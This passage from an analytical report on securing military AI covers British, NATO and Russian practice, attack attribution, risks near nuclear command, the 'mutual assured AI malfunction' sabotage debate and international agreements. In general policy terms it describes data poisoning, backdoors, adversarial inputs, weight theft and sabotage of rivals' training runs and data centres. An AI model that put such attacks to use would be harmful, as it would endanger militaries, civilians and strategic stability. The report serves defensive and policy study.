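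Russian forces in Ukraine have learned to expect jamming, and they use two kinds of drone to get around it. One kind unreels a fibre-optic cable behind it. The enemy can't jam the cable, and the pilot keeps control to the end, so the drone needs little AI, but the cable adds weight and limits the range. The other kind, such as the V2U, can finish its mission without a radio link but needs a capable processor on board. Ukrainian jamming therefore increases Russia's need for the chips it finds hardest to make.

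Russia could lose its supply of smuggled Nvidia drone modules, or a foreign intelligence service could find the smuggling route and insert altered parts. Russia has less opportunity to inspect parts bought through middlemen than a customer who buys from the maker. Both dangers are more realistic than Nvidia switching off a module remotely, which it probably can't do if the drone never connects to the company.

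### Britain's rules for each project

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers every defence project that includes AI. It requires project teams to analyse, as early as practicable, ordinary security risks and two specific kinds of attack: poisoned training data and misleading inputs that cause a wrong output. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice.

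For the vehicle detector described earlier, the team would have to record each photograph's path from the camera to the training computer. It would also have to keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and test old behaviour as well as new after each update. If it moved the detector to a different kind of computer after testing, it would have to analyse the differences, which could reveal a model that misbehaves only on the drone. If the photographs were secret, the detector would become at least as secret, because someone with the weights may be able to learn about the images.

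The directive also requires a Secure by Design approach. In 2023 the ministry began to replace accreditation, in which specialists approved a computer system at a fixed point. Project leaders now have to manage the security risk for as long as the system is in use. This suits AI better, because a detector's model may change within months of approval. The drawback is that project leaders judge the risks of systems they want to deliver, and with a deadline to meet they will find it harder to refuse a system than an independent reviewer would.

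Teams must document the origin of all training and testing data, including data from third parties, to keep out planted vulnerabilities. This rule is hard to apply to commercial language models, because nobody can fully trace their training text. Suppliers that use commercial or open-source components must also give "compelling arguments" that these don't undermine confidence in the result. An official could read the two requirements as banning commercial language models or as allowing them with a good explanation.

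The ministry admits that much of this is not yet achievable, and its cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state". It says teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will. This is honest, but a team could have a plan for a long time without complying. The directive forbids AI altogether for some uses because they involve too much uncertainty.

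Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the directive works. Its second part, which contains the practical guidance, is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a toolkit that the ministry's scientists helped create. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due in November 2026.

Britain also worries about losing access to American technology. The directive recommends that teams assess whether foreign export controls on data, algorithms or models could stop the ministry from maintaining and operating a system. It also recommends that they consider access to data and algorithms for the system's whole life when drawing up contracts. British officials have little leverage if an American supplier refuses to provide that access.

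The Laboratory for AI Security Research works on attacks for which nobody has a good defence. The government announced it in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial funding, only a little more than DARPA's two published SABER contracts combined. It brings together intelligence and defence scientists, the Alan Turing Institute and universities including Oxford and Queen's Belfast. The laboratory can find weaknesses and develop tests, but it doesn't approve weapons, so its work helps the armed forces only if project teams use it. The ministry has also paid for research on wider strategic risks, including RAND Europe's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (2024).

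### NATO's reliability principle

NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Under reliability, one of its six principles, an AI application should have a clearly defined use, and members should test its safety, security and robustness throughout its life. The strategy calls for members to protect AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage, and to develop security certification that includes stress tests. Høyheim and colleagues, the Norwegian researchers who developed a way to find backdoors, present their method as a contribution to the reliability principle.

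The principle doesn't specify how many tests are enough or what a member should do if a supplier refuses access to the weights. NATO also relies on members to adopt its technical standards. The alliance has more control over what it buys for itself. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters, so NATO commanders now depend on Palantir, as the Pentagon does.

Kunertova (2026) gives more detailed advice in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*. Her study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research centre, had NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist as a partner, but its recommendations are not NATO policy. She argues that AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences change once commanders rely on the system to see and decide. She also considers people the weakest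 element, because they fall for phishing and lose skills as they delegate tasks to machines.

She is probably right about people, but "not new in kind" goes too far. Engineers can't patch a poisoned model the way they patch ordinary software. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, from the EU's European Defence Agency, treats adversarial attacks as a serious threat to deep learning in particular. The disagreement matters for budgets because if AI attacks are only another cyber risk, NATO can leave them to its existing security staff, who may not know how to examine a training set.

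Kunertova advises NATO to keep rehearsed backup systems for passing information and to treat the electromagnetic spectrum as a distinct layer of operations. This advice applies whoever is right. She notes that shielding equipment against electromagnetic attack adds cost and weight, which is a serious drawback for armies that want cheap drones in large numbers.

### Sharing models among 32 members

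NATO's members would benefit from pooling their data. A detector trained on images of both Norwegian snow and Turkish mountains should work in more conditions than one trained on either alone. But each country decides whether to release its own secrets, and a photograph may reveal the satellite that took it. Under the British rule, a model trained on pooled secret images would be at least as secret as the images, so fewer people could use it.

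Copies are another problem. Suppose n members each hold the weights, and each has a chance p of losing them to a spy in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one member loses them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2 per cent, an invented figure, the chance is about 10 per cent for five members and 48 per cent for all 32. Uneven security makes this worse. If the five admit a sixth member whose own chance is 20 per cent, the group's risk rises from 10 to 28 per cent. The other five then suffer most of the harm from a weakness they can't fix. Excluding an ally for poor security is also politically awkward, and a member without the model may fight less effectively beside the others.

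NATO could instead run one copy and let members send it questions. That keeps the weights in one place, but all members lose the service if an enemy cuts the connection. Another option is federated learning, in which each member trains the model on its own data and shares only the changes to the weights. Each member keeps its raw photographs, though the changes can still reveal something about them. An enemy inside one member's network could also send poisoned changes to everyone.

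### Exclusion, certification, secrecy and shared standards

The four approaches protect against different attackers, and most governments combine them.

| Approach | Where it is strongest | Protects best against | Does little against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding foreign technology | China, Russia | Foreign suppliers who alter or withdraw a product | Decoys, bribed staff, poisoned domestic data | Weaker or scarcer products, smuggling |
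| Evidence and certification | Britain | Careless suppliers, flaws that tests can reveal | Backdoors whose trigger never appears in a test | Time and scarce specialists |
| Secrecy | All, in different degrees | Attackers who need exact details of a model | Attacks developed on similar models | Fewer people who can find faults |
| Shared standards | NATO | Gaps between allies' checks | Members who don't apply them | Slow agreement, weaknesses in common |

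Exclusion makes the most sense for a country with a large technology industry and good reason to fear losing foreign supplies. China meets both conditions better than Russia. Britain could not replace American chips and models at a tolerable price, so it has to ask for evidence about products it doesn't control. A small NATO member may not have enough specialists even to check that evidence.

Secrecy is easy, but it protects AI systems less than its popularity suggests. In RAND's small image experiment, an attacker with no inside knowledge of the model did almost as much damage as one with an exact copy. Kunertova recommends that NATO hide its sensitive AI in a "black box" that adversaries can't understand, while staying accountable internally. That may deter an enemy who can't tell which attacks will work. But it becomes a problem when allies can't inspect the AI either, because they then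 have to rely on another country's assurances about a targeting system.

NATO members can share test methods and descriptions of attacks more safely than model weights or raw images. A small army could benefit from a large ally's red team without receiving the ally's model. The large ally would have to disclose which attacks had worked, and it may hesitate because that information would also be useful to Russia.

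## Deterrence, escalation and agreements between rivals

States that guard their own military AI also prepare to attack their rivals' systems. Victims can't easily tell an attack from an accident, or spying from preparation for sabotage, so a failure in a crisis could lead a government to retaliate against a state that did nothing. Some strategists want states to rule out such attacks, at least on systems connected to nuclear weapons. Others think the threat of sabotage could restrain a dangerous AI race. Existing international agreements hardly deal with either idea.

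### Why defenders also prepare attacks

An army that expects its enemy to choose targets with AI has an obvious reason to sabotage the enemy's system. It has to prepare before war starts, because agents may need years to get into a closed network, and poisoned examples have to be in a dataset before the enemy trains on it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write that spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it are the mandate of intelligence agencies and cyber commands "even in low-stakes situations". Both work at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and favour threats of sabotage, but opponents of such threats would hardly dispute this point.

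Attack and defense require the same knowledge, and an agency that has it must sometimes choose between the two uses. The American National Security Agency reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years. Someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, hackers used it in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Rival armies build much of their AI with the same free software and often run it on Nvidia's chips. An agency that finds a flaw in that software or those chips can tell the maker and lose a way into the rival's systems, or keep quiet and leave its own forces exposed.

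Cyberattacks have rarely achieved as much as governments hoped. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that cyber weapons have almost always had limited, tactical uses. Attackers struggled to predict their effects, to work within secrecy rules and to find enough experts. He expects AI agents to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If he is right, states may launch many more attacks without getting much better at predicting the consequences. Data poisoning is especially hard to contain because decision-support systems mix military data with commercial and public sources. Homeland Security News Wire warns that an attack meant to fool a targeting system could also cause economic losses and civilian harm.

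### When spying looks like preparation for sabotage

A hacker who wants to copy a model's weights often needs administrator rights on the computers that hold them, and the same rights would let the hacker replace the weights. A defender who sees the login therefore can't tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage. The intruder's government may not have decided either, since it can collect information now and keep the option of sabotage for later.

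A state may break into a rival's network solely to learn whether an attack is coming, but the rival has good reason to treat the break-in as the start of one. If the rival responds by breaking into the first state's networks, both become less secure even though neither planned an attack. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma in a 2017 book.

Investigators can sometimes infer an intruder's purpose from the target. In February 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, of preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure. The hackers had been inside some networks for at least five years. The agencies based their conclusion partly on the victims, which included water and energy companies and did not fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. The same reasoning would be much less useful for an intrusion into Maven, which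 contains plenty of secrets worth stealing. A careful intelligence service could reduce the danger of its spying being mistaken for sabotage by staying out of training data and update channels, but the defender couldn't be sure that it had.

### RAND Europe's five scenarios

RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, published on 29 September 2026, examines how attacks on AI in the armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. RAND Europe conducted the study for the British Foreign Office and drew its findings from five scenarios. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* summarises the findings.

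Researchers have found that the vulnerability of British AI undermines the credibility of the country's defence, and that the perception of vulnerability among rivals and allies is enough to do so. They also found that attacks on AI may shift the balance from defence towards offence. If attacking becomes easier than defending, a government has more to gain from moving first and more to fear from waiting. Published experiments give mixed evidence for such a shift. A few hundred documents can plant a crude backdoor in a language model, but painted patterns meant to fool cameras have worked poorly outdoors.

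The researchers point out that models also fail without being attacked. A state that can't tell such a failure from an attack may miscalculate, and its rival may mistrust its reaction. As tools for attacking AI become cheaper, criminals and militant groups also become possible suspects. The researchers also find that some command and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attacker could damage the nuclear side by accident.

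Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop, but not how likely it is. RAND Europe's own 2024 study of military AI stressed "deep uncertainty" about the technology's effects, so the 2026 findings are best read as a list of dangers worth preparing for. The researchers advise governments to treat attacks on AI as a risk to strategic stability as well as a technical problem. They recommend preparing fallback options, reviewing serious incidents, sharing more information with allies, and agreeing on red lines and communication channels with adversaries. They also observe that proposals for governing military AI rarely address attacks on it.

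A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), covers non-nuclear command and control, the processes commanders use to direct their forces. It notes that civilians own much of the computing and communications equipment that armed forces now use. An attack on a command system may therefore hit a company first, and an ordinary equipment failure at a company may look like an attack on the armed forces.

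### How much one clue proves

Suppose a command system fails, and past experience suggests that 10 per cent of such failures are attacks. Investigators then find an unexplained login, a clue that is three times as likely after an attack as after an accident. The odds of an attack change as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the clue after an attack / chance of the clue after an accident).

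The odds before were 1 to 9, so they are now 3 to 9. The probability of an attack has risen to

3 / (3 + 9) = 25 per cent.

As with alarms from backdoor detectors, the low starting rate keeps the result low.

For a commander whose early-warning screens have just gone blank, an accident is still three times as likely as an attack. Whether 25 per cent is enough to act on depends on the action. Let C be the harm from acting if the failure was an accident, and B the harm that acting prevents if it was an attack. Acting makes sense when the probability of an attack is above

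C / (B + C).

Switching to a backup system does little harm, even if there was no attack. Suppose C, the harm of acting on a false alarm, is 1 and B, the benefit of acting on a real attack, is 20. With these invented values, the commander should switch if the probability of an attack is above about 5 per cent, so an initial estimate of 10 per cent is enough to switch at once. Striking back at the suspected attacker could start a war with an innocent state. If C is 100 and B is 10, the threshold is about 91 per cent. To raise the estimate from 10 per cent to that level, the evidence would have to be 90 times as likely after an attack as after an accident.

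A second, independent clue as strong as the first would raise the probability to 50 per cent. But attackers can plant clues. Before the 2018 Winter Olympics opened, Russian military hackers attacked the games' computers with malware that contained false signs of North Korean authorship.

The commander also needs to know who was responsible. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the failure was caused by an attack, and a particular rival is behind 60 per cent of such attacks, the chance that this rival caused the failure is 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 per cent. Even then, the rival might have crashed the system by mistake while spying.

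In a crisis, rivals have more reason to attack, but the systems also meet unusual inputs and fail more often by themselves. Suppose attacks become ten times as frequent and accidents three times as frequent. The odds of an attack rather than an accident, before any clue, are then 10 to 27. The unexplained login raises the probability of an attack to 53 per cent, whereas in peacetime an accident remained much more likely even after the same clue. A government that accounts only for the increase in attacks will be too quick to blame its rival.

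Reliably attributing an attack takes far longer than a nuclear crisis allows. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack, whereas a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. Investigators cannot work that fast, so armed forces have to prepare backups and keep reliable records beforehand. They can also decide in advance which precautions are mild enough to take on weak evidence. Putting bombers on alert may seem mild at home, but a rival that doesn't know the other side's screens have gone blank may mistake the alert for preparation to attack.

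### Failures near nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, includes the sensors that detect an attack and the links that carry a leader's orders. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes warning systems that combine satellite, radar and cyber intelligence, and AI tools that help commanders analyse that intelligence. People keep sole authority to launch, but some strategists doubt that people will have much control in practice if a leader has minutes to decide and relies on a machine's summary.

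Interference with military AI could lead to nuclear escalation even if a state keeps AI out of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) describes two ways this could happen. In the first, an attacker corrupts an ordinary surveillance system that identifies missile launchers, the system's false reports reach nuclear warning systems, and leaders conclude that an attack is coming. In the second, linked conventional systems fail one after another until a state sees a limited nuclear strike as its last way to restore deterrence. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the second requires many things to go wrong.

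Equipment shared between conventional and nuclear forces makes unintended escalation more plausible. American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, and they helped warn troops in Iraq of an Iranian attack in January 2020. An enemy trying to disable a conventional missile defence might therefore disable nuclear warning too. A RAND project on a possible war between NATO and Russia explores how such overlaps could cause unintended escalation. America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on nuclear command and warning systems among those that might justify a nuclear response. Russia's published policy of 2020 likewise included attacks on sites whose loss would prevent its nuclear forces from responding.

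False warnings of attack have occurred without enemy interference. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American displays show Soviet missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and saw no missiles. An AI system that merges data from all the sensors into one picture is useful against decoys, but it could remove that check. Warning officers therefore need separate access to each sensor's unprocessed data.

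Kunertova is less worried about AI as such. After interviews, a workshop and scenario exercises, she concluded that using AI offensively does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, and that leaders respond instead to the choice of target, the damage and the casualties. But she accepts that AI leaves more room for error and misperception, and a leader misinformed about the casualties will respond to a false figure. Her view therefore conflicts with Saltini's less than it first appears to.

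The evidence on both sides is thin. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) calls much of the discussion alarmist and unspecific, and acknowledges that studying nuclear war is unavoidably abstract. It still lists the disruption of command systems as one of three ways new technology threatens stability. The other two are making a first strike more effective and changing how states protect their ability to strike back. A state that fears losing that ability has a reason to use its weapons early.

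### The case for ruling out attacks

Nuclear powers could promise not to interfere with one another's nuclear command and warning systems, including the AI that supplies information to them. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research centre, has proposed this kind of restraint for cyber operations. Each side benefits if its rival has a warning system it can trust, because the rival is then less likely to launch in error. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1972, when they agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance with arms limits.

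A critic would reply that nobody could verify the promise. A country can't count the programs a rival has hidden in its networks the way it can count missile silos from space. If it finds one, it still has to work out who put it there and whether it was for spying. The promise would also have to specify which systems it covers. Publishing a list of protected systems would help an enemy choose targets, and a state might list ordinary military systems to shield them. In a conventional war, few generals would willingly leave an enemy's targeting system alone just because it shared a satellite with nuclear forces.

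These objections weaken the promise but don't make it worthless. It would give officials a reason to refuse a risky operation and make it harder for a government to excuse one that became public. The best systems to cover are those used almost entirely for nuclear warning, since a state gives up little in a conventional war by not attacking them. States can also act alone. Saltini wants them to keep AI out of critical nuclear functions and to be able to return to manual control. Ellison and colleagues suggest that European governments limit AI in decisions about force, partly as a signal to China.

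### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Other strategists see the threat of sabotage as a useful deterrent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a name meant to recall the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that if one state seemed about to get it alone, its rivals would fear permanent domination and would sabotage the project first. Knowing this, no state would make an aggressive bid for superintelligence.

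The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival would begin with espionage, then secretly damage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. Missile strikes would be the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make these steps clear in advance, and eventually to let inspectors check data centres.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) applies to the development of future systems, so a government could support it and still want to protect nuclear warning systems and military AI already in use from attack. In practice the targets overlap, because the companies that train the most advanced models also supply the Pentagon. An attack on one of their data centres might cut off software that an army is using, and the victim could easily mistake an attempt to delay a research project for the start of a war.

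In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually and nobody knows which advance should trigger sabotage. A rival may hide a project or spread it over many sites. An attack might fail, a destroyed data centre can be rebuilt, and the victim might retaliate. They also doubt that one state will gain a decisive lead, partly because its rivals could steal its model.

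Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by preventing a threat, so it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack. That is a fair answer about whether sabotage can stop a project, but a victim that can't identify the attacker may still punish the wrong state.

Hendrycks and Khoja also propose a red line at the point where AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would give rivals enough time to react. However, companies can automate research gradually and keep a few people nominally in charge, so rivals may disagree about whether anyone has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity can help, as it does in deterring cyberattacks on the American power grid.

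A sabotage threat also requires good intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes. According to *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, MAIM would deter only if states could recognise a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but poor visibility is a bigger problem for a policy that requires states to act on what they see than for a policy of restraint.

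The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised a more basic objection. If a state stops its project, it loses the project, and if a rival sabotages it, it also loses the project. Why would it stop? Suppose success is worth V to the state, racing costs K, and rivals sabotage the project with probability q. Racing still pays if

(1 − q) × V > K.

If a state values superintelligence at 100 and racing to build it costs 20, sabotage has to be more than 80 per cent likely to deter that state. If the value is 1,000, sabotage has to be more than 98 per cent likely. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) need leaders to believe that superintelligence is enormously valuable, since otherwise nobody would risk sabotage to prevent it. But the same belief makes leaders harder to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that open preparations for sabotage would make racing more expensive,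 because the state would have to protect its project heavily. They add that even a state determined to race might choose a less dangerous method.

Protection from foreign interference is where MAIM conflicts most directly with the security measures that Western governments and laboratories want. The draft SL5 standard is meant to keep out the most capable states, but MAIM depends on those states being able to get in. Its supporters advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that defences that stopped covert sabotage and cyberattacks would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Leaving laboratories vulnerable is also risky, because the weakness that lets China interrupt an American project may also let a criminal steal the model.

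Two of the RAND critics have since offered alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival gains less by attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience seems the better basis for protecting military systems already in use. An army with working backups loses less to sabotage and accidents, and has more time to find out which has happened. Resilience doesn't solve the problem MAIM addresses, because a resilient country racing to build advanced AI can still frighten its rivals.

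### What existing agreements cover

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Under it, governments should test the safety and security of their own military AI throughout its life and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would help against interference, but the declaration doesn't call on states to refrain from attacking each other's systems. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version states endorsed in November 2023 left this out. The declaration isn't legally binding and has no inspectors.

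The Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of meetings on responsible AI in the military domain. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed text that called for human control over nuclear decisions. At the third meeting, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, according to Reuters, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The texts focus on how states should use their own systems, and none of them bans interference or provides for verification.

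In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views. In late 2025 the assembly passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, which the United States and Russia opposed. Separate talks in Geneva on human control over autonomous weapons operate by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. None of these efforts has produced a rule that a state could cite if another state poisoned its detector.

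In 2015 a UN group of 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for behaviour in cyberspace, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Under these norms, states should protect the integrity of supply chains and try to prevent "harmful hidden functions" in technology. A backdoor planted in a commercial AI model would fit that description. But the norms don't mention AI, and nobody checks compliance unless a victim finds the backdoor and publishes the evidence.

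*AI and International Security* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), separates failures caused by AI's own limitations from those caused by deliberate attacks. It was written to prepare for confidence-building measures, which are modest steps rivals take to reduce misunderstanding, such as warning each other about military exercises. The distinction is useful for drafting an agreement, though officials may not know at first which kind of failure they are reporting.

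The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Before Xi met President Trump in September 2026, The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*, an opinion article from Hong Kong, urged them to adopt a binding accord and joint early warning of AI-driven cyber threats. The result was more modest. Axios reported that on 25 September the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A further exchange was due by November. The announcements do not appear to have included a ban on interference or inspections.

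Such a channel might help a government explain mistakes like the false report about a Chinese ship earlier that year. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", according to NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. If American forces had boarded the ship, Beijing would have had to decide whether the report was a mistake or a pretext. The United States could have used the channel to explain, but only if China had answered. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

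A denial over such a channel would be weak evidence of innocence. If an innocent state always denies responsibility and a guilty one does so nine times out of ten, a denial would lower the commander's estimate of the chance of an attack only from 25 per cent to 23 per cent. Information that the other side can check would help more, such as a warning about malicious software that has hit both countries. The conversation also gives engineers more time to find the fault.

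| Instrument | Who joined | Does it address interference? | Could anyone verify compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration (2023) | Nearly 60 states; not China or Russia | Only through the security of a state's own systems | No |
| REAIM texts (2023–2026) | The US in 2023 and 2024, China only in 2023 | No ban | No |
| UN resolution on military AI (2024) | 159 states in favour; Russia and North Korea against | No ban | It sets no specific limit to check |
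| UN cyber norms (2015) | Endorsed by the General Assembly | Hidden functions and supply chains, but not AI by name | Only if someone discovers a violation |
| US–China dialogue (2026) | The two governments | A channel for incidents, no announced ban | Each can see whether the other answers |

A promise to report interference is easier to check than a promise not to interfere. Under a September 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow must notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, but China isn't a party to it. A similar agreement between Washington and Beijing could cover AI that feeds information to nuclear warning systems, and it would apply before anyone knew whether the cause was an attack or a fault. Each government would have to be willing to tell a rival, during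 a crisis, that its own warning system might not be working.
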